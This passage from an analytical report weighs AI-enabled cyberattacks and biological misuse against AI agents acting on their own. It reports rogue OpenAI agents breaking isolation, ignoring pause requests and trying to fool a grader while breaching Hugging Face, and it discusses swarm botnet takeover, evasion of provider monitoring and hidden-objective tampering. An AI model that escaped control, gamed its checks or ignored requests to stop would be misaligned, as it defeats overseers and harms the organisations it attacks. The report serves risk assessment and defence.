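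Partial isolation gave less protection than OpenAI expected. Its agents were supposed to be isolated from each other and from the internet, but one shared service broke both kinds of isolation. Counting open connections would have made the test environment look safe. AISI later ran its hardest test with the internet off, which is a safer approach for dangerous tests but rules out much useful work.

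The evidence that the agents could take over is much weaker. They depended on computing power that OpenAI paid for. They worked at cross purposes, ignored each other's requests to pause, and by 13 July had not found a general way to fool the grader. The investigators saw no plan to gain lasting control over people, but they did not examine whether the agents would have done more harm in other circumstances. An AI could be dangerous without such a plan, but a takeover would need far more persistence than these agents showed.

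The same skills would be useful to a person who wanted to do harm. OpenAI expects attackers to deliberately build groups of agents like this one and considers such attacks a credible near-term threat. Those attackers could choose their targets and would not have to wait for an agent to find a way out by accident.

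## People using AI to attack connected systems

By the time OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, people had been deliberately using AI agents to break into organisations for about a year. The Japan Times (2025) reported an early case: one hacker used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health-care providers and emergency services, and demanded ransoms of up to $500,000. The hacker directed that operation closely, but in several later campaigns people left most of the work to the AI.

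### Three documented campaigns

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks by a group that the company calls GTG-1002 and believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. In September 2025 Anthropic found the group attacking about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and confirmed that it had broken into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude Code did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The human operators chose the targets and decided when to start breaking in, whether to use stolen passwords and which data to keep.

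In one example, the AI worked for one to four hours and its operators for two to ten minutes. A person who spends ten minutes on each four-hour job could in principle supervise 24 at once. But the AI sometimes made things up. It claimed to have passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

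One person apparently breached nine Mexican government agencies. VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* dates the breach from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026 and reports that the attacker used both Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. According to ThreatCluster's *AI-Driven Cyberattack Compromises Nine Mexican Government Agencies*, Claude Code ran about 75 per cent of the remote commands, and outdated security was a significant reason the attacker succeeded. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the attacker did some of the work by hand and took 150 gigabytes of data, including 195 million citizen records. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so the number of records is not the number of victims.

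These details come from Gambit Security, a company that found the attacker's conversations with Claude while looking for signs of hacking online. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that Gambit released its first findings when it announced that it had raised $61 million, so it had a reason to want attention. But it also had recovered records of the attack, which are much better evidence than a guess based on the code's style. OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, adds little independent support because an AI wrote the summary.

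Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a Chinese-speaking group, GTG-10007, that targeted about 50 organisations. Its members probably lived in Changsha, and two were undergraduates at a school of computing. Their AI agents looked for flaws in security products, scouted foreign government networks and collected public military documents. Some of this work continued while the operators were away, but the operators built the system, read its output and took part in the break-ins. They got into a retailer's live systems and took students' personal data from an education company and citizens' names, telephone numbers and addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

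| | GTG-1002 | Mexican agencies | GTG-10007 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker | Group with suspected Chinese state backing | Apparently one person | Chinese-speaking group that included two students |
| AI's share | 80–90% of tactical work | About 75% of remote commands | Large, but Anthropic gives no figure |
| People's part | Chose targets and approved the main steps | Directed the attack and did some of it by hand | Built the system and took part in break-ins |
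| Connections used | Claude, and the victims' networks | Claude, GPT-4.1 and government servers | Claude, cloud storage and business networks |
| Confirmed harm | A handful of break-ins and stolen data | 150 gigabytes of stolen data | Three compromised organisations, two with stolen personal data |
| Who verified it | Anthropic | Gambit | Anthropic |

All these attackers needed a connection to the AI as well as to the victim, which gave Anthropic a chance to notice them and close their accounts. This safeguard is unreliable, though. The September report also describes a French-speaking activist who attacked European political organisations for a month using only AI access stolen from other customers. The activist tracked 42 targets and got into at least 14.

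### Reports from Google and government agencies

In May 2026 Google announced that it had found a software exploit that it believed someone had built with AI, and that finding it might have prevented a large attack. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* reports that as late as September, Google had not seen AI run a real attack from start to finish. By November Google believed it had seen one. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that looked for flaws in widely used software and exploited them without human involvement. The stolen data suggested that its targets were French media, entertainment and education websites.

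This was still misuse, unlike the unsanctioned break-in at Hugging Face, because people built the system to attack and it did what they wanted. But when people aren't involved in the individual steps of an attack, an attacker could cause harm while asleep, and the victims might have nobody to negotiate with in time to stop it.

ARTEX was the tool that worried governments most in late 2026. A Chinese engineer had released it that summer for testing an organisation's own defences. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* summarises the FBI's 13 November warning that people with little technical skill could use ARTEX to attack many targets at once. Attackers had stolen personal information about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. They had also gained access to more than 2,250 other organisations' systems by compromising customers of one backup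 service.

ARTEX does not include an AI model, so users connect it to one they choose. The FBI found that most chose Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's, partly because these were cheap and rarely refused such work. The engineer withdrew ARTEX in October, but copies continued to spread. Therefore, no single company could shut down the attacks by closing accounts, the way Anthropic had shut down GTG-1002.

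CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports "numerous incidents" involving ARTEX and similar tools at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. CISA would not tell reporters how many federal agencies the attackers had hit, according to Greig's *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (2026).

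American officials also suspect that hackers linked to China used ARTEX to enter systems connected to the FBI and the Agriculture Department. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* notes that the FBI's alert did not make this connection, that China denies involvement and that the full impact is unclear. Hindustan Times' *China-linked hackers likely breached US agencies like FBI and CIA, using AI* adds that it was unclear whether the intrusions went beyond the opportunistic probing of earlier years. These incidents are therefore much weaker evidence than the campaigns in which investigators recovered the attacker's own records.

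### What the attackers could have done without AI

CISA says these tools do not change attackers' tactics or the weaknesses they look for. Anthropic found that none of the cyber operations in its September report depended on an entirely new technique. AI mostly made familiar attacks cheaper and faster, although the person carrying one out may never have done so before.

AI is mainly a substitute for labour for groups that already have money and professional operators. GTG-1002 had both and relied mainly on common, freely available tools, so it could probably have done most of its work without AI. With more staff, it could have attacked the same 30 organisations, perhaps over a longer period. The September report also covers a Russian operation that public reporting links to Midnight Blizzard, a group that was spying on governments long before Claude existed.

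The Mexican case is harder to judge because the attacker's own skill is unclear. Lone hackers broke into government systems before AI, and the agencies' poor security would have helped any intruder. But breaking into nine agencies in about two months is a lot of work for one person, so AI probably explains the scale of the attack better than it explains the first break-in.

GTG-10007 comes closest to having gained a new ability. In one month, one of its AI systems produced more than a dozen possible findings of previously unknown flaws in network equipment, though some may have been wrong. Specialist companies and intelligence agencies already do such research, but a group that included undergraduates would probably have struggled to do it at that pace without AI. The group confirmed several flaws in a major security product, but only in its own laboratory.

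Lower costs change which victims are worth attacking. Suppose an attack costs *c*, succeeds with probability *s* and earns *V* if it succeeds. It pays when

V > c / s.

If *s* is 10 per cent and an attack costs $10,000 in labour, the attacker needs a target worth at least $100,000. If AI cuts the cost to $200, a target worth $2,000 is enough. These numbers are invented, but $200 is close to the cost of a typical successful run in the AI Security Institute's hardest test. Schools, small firms and town water utilities could become profitable targets even if AI never discovered a new kind of attack. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), the security researcher Florian Roth argues that obscure organisations used to be fairly safe because skilled hackers were scarce and spent their time on more valuable targets.

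AI also lets one group attack more victims at once. CrowdStrike reported that a Chinese group used ARTEX to breach about 140 targets in 11 days. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes attackers who used AI agents to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of passwords and other credentials in under six hours.

Speed matters most just after a software company publishes a fix, because the fix can reveal the flaw to attackers before every customer has installed it. Suppose that half the customers install it within ten days, half of the rest in the next ten days, and so on. If an attack is ready after thirty days, 12.5 per cent of customers are still exposed, compared with 98 per cent if it is ready after six hours. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) reports that attackers now sometimes have an attack ready within hours of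 a fix.

Anthropic has also studied 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the most dangerous users now stand out for how well they organise AI agents rather than for their technical skill. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3 per cent of the accounts used AI to make malicious software and other attack tools. CyberScoop summarises Anthropic's later findings as showing that state hackers have lost their skill advantage over lone criminals. That may be true of many break-ins, but states can still be patient, protect their hackers from arrest and, as in Ukraine, use missiles as well.

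### How far to trust these reports

AI developers can report only the misuse they detect on their own systems, so their reports leave out users who evade detection. Anthropic acknowledges that it could observe GTG-1002's use of Claude but not of other models. It can see an operator ask Claude to sort stolen data, for example, but may not know what the operator does with the data afterwards.

The companies also stand to gain from these accounts. A developer that catches spies looks vigilant, and reporting an attack by its model also publicizes what the model can do. Google announced its November findings alongside a product for defending against such attacks. These interests don't make the reports false, but they make independent confirmation valuable. Microsoft described part of the Russian operation in July, two months before Anthropic did, so that case is more credible than one that rests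 on a single company's account.

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public list of attacks in which reports state or credibly suspect the use of AI, had 289 entries by 17 November. Only 57 of them had two or more independent publishers. Entries rose from 80 in 2025 to 177 in the first ten and a half months of 2026, and the share in which AI carried out attack work itself rose from 16 to 45 per cent. The list counts only published reports, so some of the rise in entries may come from companies looking harder and journalists taking more interest. More reporting would not so easily explain the larger share of cases in which AI carried out attack work itself.

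The amount of activity can also be a poor guide to harm. The September report describes a French advertising company that used Claude to fill about 70 fake news websites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, but most of the articles Anthropic found drew little visible response from real readers. More autonomy does not necessarily mean more damage either, because a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins in the report.

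None of these cases comes near a catastrophe. The confirmed harm is mostly stolen data, extortion and the cost of repairs, and is less than the harm NotPetya caused. The water-utility attacks of July 2026 disrupted essential services more directly, but the attackers are not known to have used AI.

However, the harm was limited partly because of what the attackers wanted. Spies usually prefer their victims' systems to keep working, and extortionists need a victim who can pay. GTG-10007 showed that it could alter the retailer's live systems. In another case, criminals claimed they could remotely control the current in the home electric-car chargers of an energy company's customers. A group with the same access but more intent on destruction could do more damage, as the hackers did in Ukraine in 2015, although it would still have to overcome manual controls and repair crews.

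### Whether defenders are keeping up

Defenders can use the same AI. Google has agents that find flaws in software and others that repair them. Anthropic used Claude to analyse GTG-1002's activity, and Hugging Face's own AI helped it notice OpenAI's agents. EconoTimes' *GAO Says AI Expands Cyberattack Reach While Aiding U.S. Defenders* (2026) reports that the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, also sees AI helping both attackers and defenders.

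Current attack tools have weaknesses that defenders can exploit. They tend to be fast but easy to detect, and Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre expects them to trigger decoys. Amazon's decoys recorded ARTEX agents at work for about a month in the autumn. Many attacks also fail. After a software company fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but most did not work.

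Even so, attackers seem to have gained more in late 2026. Companies that help victims of hacking told Reuters in November that they had seen 30 to 100 per cent more breaches in the past month than in the same period a year earlier. In August, Google counted 22 zero-days (flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker knows of them), up from an average of 11 a month earlier in 2026 and eight a month in 2025. Neither figure shows how much of the increase came from AI, and better detection may account for some of it. But both are consistent with CISA and the FBI's descriptions of cheaper and faster attacks.

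Successful defence is also harder to see, because a flaw repaired in time never becomes an incident. The figures may therefore make defenders look less effective than they are. Part of their difficulty is that they still have to respond after finding a problem. Roth points out that an alert may arrive in seconds while the decision to take an important system offline still takes an hour. An executive at the security company Elastic, quoted in MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, wants AI to handle more of the response. His company would benefit from that, but people alone seem unlikely to stop an intruder who needs only minutes.

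Automatic defence can also be dangerous in a highly connected world. Officials have warned that hurried repairs to flaws found by AI could cause outages, and CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024 showed how far one defender's mistake can spread. The gains will probably be uneven too, because Google can repair its own software quickly, while a small town may have nobody free to install the repair.

Much of the official advice is therefore to reduce connections. CISA's first recommendation is to take systems off the public internet where possible, and Roth wants organisations to keep only the features and outside links that people need for their work. This should help against both a criminal using ARTEX and a rogue agent.

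### Biological research and weapons

Disconnecting power stations and pumps would do little to stop someone who uses AI to design a biological weapon. Anthropic's September report includes five cases of biological research that could have harmful uses. The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they meant harm.

In one case, Anthropic's filters blocked requests for help with a grant application that proposed altering chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways that could make it more dangerous. The requests came through a service that gave dozens of scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the service's operator was back within days and later sent other companies' models the requests that Claude would refuse. Claude also helped edit the group's later research papers, so the safeguards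 stopped only part of the work.

Another researcher spent weeks planning work on bird flu in mammals. The filters kept this person on Anthropic's weakest models, and the company estimates that the help was mostly clerical. In a third case, Opus 5 took about an hour to draft an entire grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox. The filters did not stop it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. They also did little to stop two projects on venoms and toxins. Anthropic had designed the filters to keep novices from making known weapons, but these projects involved trained people working on new compounds with possible medical uses.

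The laboratory trial found no clear benefit from AI for novices, but the scientists in these cases already had training and, in some cases, laboratories. The cases show that such people want AI's help and can get some of it, but not that anyone made a weapon or that AI removed the hardest part of making one. Anthropic does not consider them evidence of an imminent threat. An accident during legitimate research could also release a dangerous virus.

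An AI company's only chance to notice someone preparing a biological attack is through that person's connection to its model. Someone who ran an open-weight model on a private computer would not need that connection.

Conventional weapons raise the same difficulty. The September report describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software for rockets. Anthropic's filters blocked many but not all of the group's requests. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and Anthropic banned its accounts. By then the group had built simulation software that ran offline without Claude, which it could still use after the ban.

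## Expert judgement on which danger is larger and sooner

Experts mostly regard human misuse of AI as a nearer danger than an AI acting on its own, but they disagree about how bad either could become. Governments and companies depend on their judgement because records of past misuse cannot show how likely a much worse attack is, or how the two dangers compare.

### The International AI Safety Report

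*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) assesses both dangers using evidence from before December 2025. More than 100 experts took part, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. The summary does not rank the two dangers. It treats malicious use as one group of risks and puts loss of control in another, malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability.

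Much of the evidence for malicious use comes from real cases. Bengio and colleagues find strong evidence that criminals and state-sponsored attackers use AI in cyber operations. They also cite a competition in which an AI system found 77 per cent of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software. The evidence on biological weapons is less direct. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons, but it is hard to tell how much a lack of materials still holds novices back.

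Bengio and colleagues are much less sure how much harm AI has added. The amount of data stolen with ten major ransomware families rose by 92.7 per cent, but they think AI played only a limited part in the growth of data theft. They think AI very likely contributed to the rise in phishing (tricking people into giving away passwords or money). Attacks may also seem more common because defenders have become better at detecting them.

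They describe loss of control as scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. They conclude that current systems lack the capabilities for this but are improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. Models have also become more likely to recognise when someone is testing them and to find loopholes in the tests, so researchers could miss a dangerous capability. Evidence about risks from future systems comes mainly from modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

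The difference in evidence is a good reason to think misuse is the nearer danger, but a poor guide to which danger is larger. Victims of misuse and closed accounts can already be counted, but there would be no similar record of AI escaping control until it was able to, however large that danger might be.

Some of the findings are also out of date. Bengio and colleagues knew of no real cyberattack that AI had carried out from start to finish, but by November 2026 Google believed it had seen one. The July break-in at Hugging Face still would not meet Bengio and colleagues' description of lost control, because OpenAI could shut its agents down once it knew what they were doing.

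### Priorities and surveys

A group of Chinese institutions wrote the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) with advice from experts in several countries. The paper places misuse and crime among the three most pressing kinds of risk, together with false information and failures in critical systems. It describes catastrophic and existential risks as potentially severe but uncertain, because nobody knows enough about what would trigger them.

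These priorities depend on how urgent a danger is and how severe its consequences could be. Urgency depends on the harm already happening, how fast it spreads and how much time remains to intervene. Severity depends on how far the harm could reach, how long it would last and whether anyone could reverse it. A less urgent danger can be more severe. The World Internet Conference wants developers to test for severe and irreversible dangers before they release a model, without waiting for incidents.

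However, the conference's categories don't quite separate harm caused by people from harm caused by AI acting alone. Its catastrophic category includes both loss of control and AI that makes dangerous capabilities easier for people to obtain. A terrorist who used AI to make a pathogen could belong there as well as under misuse. The categories therefore support the claim that everyday misuse is more urgent, but they don't show that the worst catastrophe would come from an AI acting alone.

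Incident counts have a similar limitation. A monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, recorded about 2,700 AI incidents and hazards in 2024, 4,600 in 2025 and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about 50 per cent higher than in 2025. But the monitor collects media reports and sorts them automatically, so the World Internet Conference warns against reading the increase as growth in actual incidents. The records also mix fraud with other problems, such as disputes over automated decisions.

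An expert survey comes closer to comparing the two dangers. MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the University of Queensland asked 272 international AI experts to assess 24 risks. Rai, in *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman*, reports that the study came out in July 2026 and identified five risks with the highest expected severity between 2025 and 2030:

- AI systems that develop dangerous capabilities
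- competitive pressure among developers
- AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks
- concentration of power
- false or misleading information

Weapons and cyberattacks are mostly misuse risks. Dangerous capabilities could involve either human misuse or an AI acting on its own, since an AI that can break into a power company is dangerous whether or not someone tells it to do so.

Even assuming practical measures to reduce the risk, the experts gave AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks a 12 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe over the next five years, or about 2.5 per cent a year if the chance stays constant. The study defined a catastrophe as harm such as more than a million deaths or financial losses of more than $100 billion. These outcomes are very different, because most countries would recover from a $100 billion loss, which is ten times the damage from NotPetya but less than a thousandth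 of annual world output.

The 12 per cent is therefore not an estimate of the chance that a large part of civilisation suffers, and Rai gives no matching figure for AI acting alone. The survey is decent evidence that many experts expect misuse to do more harm than steady fraud and theft would, but it doesn't show which danger is larger. The experts must also have answered before OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face attack in August, and that account might have changed some of their answers.

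### Amodei's botnet forecast

The most specific recent warning about AI acting alone came from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) considers a group of agents, which he calls a swarm, as misaligned as the ones that attacked Hugging Face but more capable. He worries that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to seize "the entire internet" through a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control.

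Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* puts the damage Amodei had in mind at "billions of dollars", but the essay itself says "hundreds of billions". The lower figure would make the event about as costly as NotPetya, and the higher one at least twenty times as costly. Even hundreds of billions would be a small share of the world's yearly output, though he expects the possible damage to keep growing if AI becomes more powerful without safeguards.

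Amodei's wording is also cautious in that he calls this a worry, gives no probability and describes what a swarm could do without predicting that it will. If the internet is working normally in late 2027, that would not prove him wrong. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (Franzen, 2026) dates the essay to 12 September 2026, so the period runs from mid-March to mid-September 2027.

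Amodei does not think misuse is a smaller or later problem. He wrote in June that AI's cyber risks were already real, that biological risks might soon follow, and that serious risks from autonomous AI might not be far behind.

His commercial position is a reason for caution. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that his company, Anthropic, is winning the race he wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf mainly objects to industry self-regulation, and agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse. A company can profit from a true warning, so the forecast needs to be judged on technical grounds.

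*Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) collects replies from security professionals. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify thinks taking over the whole internet is nearly impossible because the internet consists of many different networks and technologies. She also thinks Amodei needs to explain what "take over" would mean in practice. Greg Notch of Expel calls the idea far-fetched and complains that its supporters don't show how it would actually happen.

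Others think a swarm could do serious damage without taking over everything. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel argues that agents could do many billions of dollars of damage today by compromising a few widely used software providers. This is plausible, since CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed 8.5 million computers without any attacker. But all these people, both the worried and the sceptical, work for companies that sell security, so none of them is disinterested.

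Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, objects that a swarm of AI agents needs models and the expensive chips that run them, whereas an ordinary botnet costs little to run because it uses its victims' machines. The provider of a commercial model can watch the agents and cut them off, while somebody has to pay for the computers that run an open-weight model. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, adds in the Gulf News article that few places can host the most capable models.

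A typical successful run of the AI Security Institute's hardest test cost about $168 and took 15.4 hours. As a rough estimate, taking over a million such networks separately would cost $168 million and take ten thousand agents, working at once, about 64 days. A rich government could pay for that, but a rogue AI would have to earn or steal the money, and defenders would have two months to notice.

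The calculation assumes a separate attack on each network. But if many networks shared a flaw, the agents could write an ordinary self-spreading program to carry out most of the attacks. According to Sabin, researchers at the company Calif have used AI to help build one that could take over WeChat accounts and spread to their owners' contacts without anyone clicking a link. The agents at Hugging Face worked in a partly similar way, leaving small control programs on its servers while the models ran at OpenAI.

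Thickstun's objection is therefore stronger against an AI that copies itself everywhere than against one that controls a botnet from a few data centres. The second kind would depend on those data centres and lose control of the botnet if their owners found it. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce risks from technology, told the same article's reporters that an AI might avoid this by using rented computers elsewhere, either paying for them itself or hiding from whoever was paying. No AI is known to have kept itself running that way for long.

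At a summit in Dublin in October, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the year's incidents early warning shots, according to Rai. He said today's systems can't yet cause damage on the scale that may become possible in the coming years, but warned that major incidents could begin in 2027 if companies and governments do not strengthen their security. He was more reserved than Amodei about present systems, but their views are closer than they might seem, since Amodei was also writing about agents more capable than today's.

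By December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had solved the AI Security Institute's hardened network in every attempt, and attackers using ARTEX had reached more than 2,250 organisations through the customers of one backup service. These events make the hacking skill required by the forecast more believable. But people ordered both the tests and the attacks, so neither shows that a swarm would attack by itself, stay hidden and keep its computing power. The forecast remains open, and "the entire internet" still looks like more than agents could plausibly hold.

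### A worked example of expected harm

Suppose that misuse of AI causes 50 incidents a year and that each costs $20 million. All the numbers here are invented. The expected cost is

50 × $20 million = $1 billion a year.

Now suppose that AI acting on its own has a 0.2 per cent chance each year of causing a single event that costs $500 billion:

0.002 × $500 billion = $1 billion a year.

The two dangers have the same expected harm, although one happens almost every week and the other might never happen. After ten years there would be 500 cases of misuse on record, and a 98 per cent chance that the large event had not occurred. Someone who looked only at the record would conclude that misuse was the only danger.

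If the yearly chance of the large event were 0.4 per cent, AI acting alone would be the larger danger, with an expected cost of $2 billion.

Misuse can also be rare and severe. If there is a 0.5 per cent chance each year that a group uses AI to cause $400 billion of damage, the expected annual cost of misuse rises by $2 billion, and misuse is again the larger danger.

| Invented case | Misuse, expected yearly cost | AI acting alone, expected yearly cost |
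| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 small incidents, and a 0.2% chance of a $500 billion event | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| The chance of the $500 billion event doubles | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| A 0.5% chance of a $400 billion attack by people is added | $3 billion | $2 billion |

The survey suggests that a comparison of petty cybercrime with a robot uprising should also include severe attacks by people, which may be the most important kind of misuse. If each such attack caused losses of exactly $100 billion, the experts' estimate of 12 per cent over five years would imply an expected cost of about $2.5 billion a year, well above that of the 50 invented incidents.

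Money is also a poor measure of the worst outcomes because nobody can sensibly price human extinction or a permanent loss of control. If either danger could realistically lead to one of these outcomes, the comparison therefore depends almost entirely on how likely that is, which is what experts disagree about most.

### Where the two dangers overlap

The table treats misuse and AI acting alone as separate, but an agent that somebody releases deliberately can belong to both. Suppose such agents account for half of the $2 billion expected loss from AI acting alone in the table's second row. If those cases count as misuse, the expected loss is $2 billion from misuse and $1 billion from AI acting alone, so the ranking reverses even though the danger hasn't changed.

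Bengio and colleagues describe a less visible version, called tampering, in which someone interferes with an AI during development so that it later follows a hidden objective. Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, but nobody has established that the method would work in practice, and experts disagree about whether ordinary security would prevent it. If tampering did work, the AI might seem to have turned against its owner when it was carrying out someone else's plan.

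People and rogue agents also exploit the same weaknesses. OpenAI's agents used account credentials they found exposed on the internet, as a criminal would have. An unrepaired flaw or an open connection to a water pump helps either kind of attacker. But their motives may differ. Aguirre thinks an AI might have no clear motive to hack into a hospital, whereas criminals can demand a ransom and governments may want to harm an enemy. This difference is a good reason to expect more attacks on essential services from people than from rogue agents in the next few years.

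### Which defences help against which danger

Because the attackers use the same routes, some defences work against both. Other defences depend on who or what is attacking.

| Defence | Effect on people misusing AI | Effect on AI acting alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separated networks | Puts fewer machines within reach | Does the same, and leaves fewer places to copy itself |
| Manual fallback | Keeps services going during an attack | Does the same |
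| Patching (repairing software flaws) | Closes ways in | Closes ways in |
| Limits on access to AI | Keeps the tool from some attackers and delays others | Little effect on an agent inside its developer's own systems |
| Alignment | Helps if the model refuses harmful requests | Makes the AI less likely to exceed its instructions |

The first three do not depend on knowing which danger is larger. In the last row of the invented example, the two dangers together have an expected cost of $5 billion a year. If separated networks and manual fallback halved the damage from every attack, they would save $2.5 billion a year, however the $5 billion was divided between the two dangers. They would do less against harm that needs few connections, such as a pathogen made with AI's advice.

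Schools, hospitals and water systems can take years to repair their software and build defences, Gulf News reports. According to Rai, leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed an open letter in August warning that only months might be left to strengthen cybersecurity. The letter was about AI-enabled attacks in general, but the measures it recommends, such as replacing outdated systems and sharing threat information, would also hinder a rogue agent.

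Limits on access include checking who customers are, blocking dangerous requests and restricting some models to approved users. They would not have prevented the July attack, because OpenAI was running the agents itself with its filters switched off. They are also weak against people who use open-weight models, which developers can't recall after release, as Bengio and colleagues point out.

Alignment, which means building an AI so that its aims and behaviour match what people intend, is the main defence against an AI acting alone. But an AI that faithfully follows its user's wishes is no protection when the user is a criminal. Amodei (2026) makes much the same division in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, arguing that preventing misuse depends on the safeguards developers install and test, while keeping control of an AI depends on careful training, on being able to see what the model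 is doing inside, and on developers' willingness to hold it back.

Sometimes a defence against one danger makes the other harder to handle. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) gives restricted access as an example of a measure that could reduce one risk from AI while increasing another. Hugging Face had this problem in July while defending itself against runaway agents. The safeguards in commercial AI models, which were meant to stop human hackers, hampered its investigation.

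Loosening the safeguards for everyone would help criminals as well as the next victim. Some developers instead give approved organisations access to products that they withhold from the public. A hospital or small software company would have to apply before an attack, because a developer can't check a stranger's identity and motives in the few hours that may matter.
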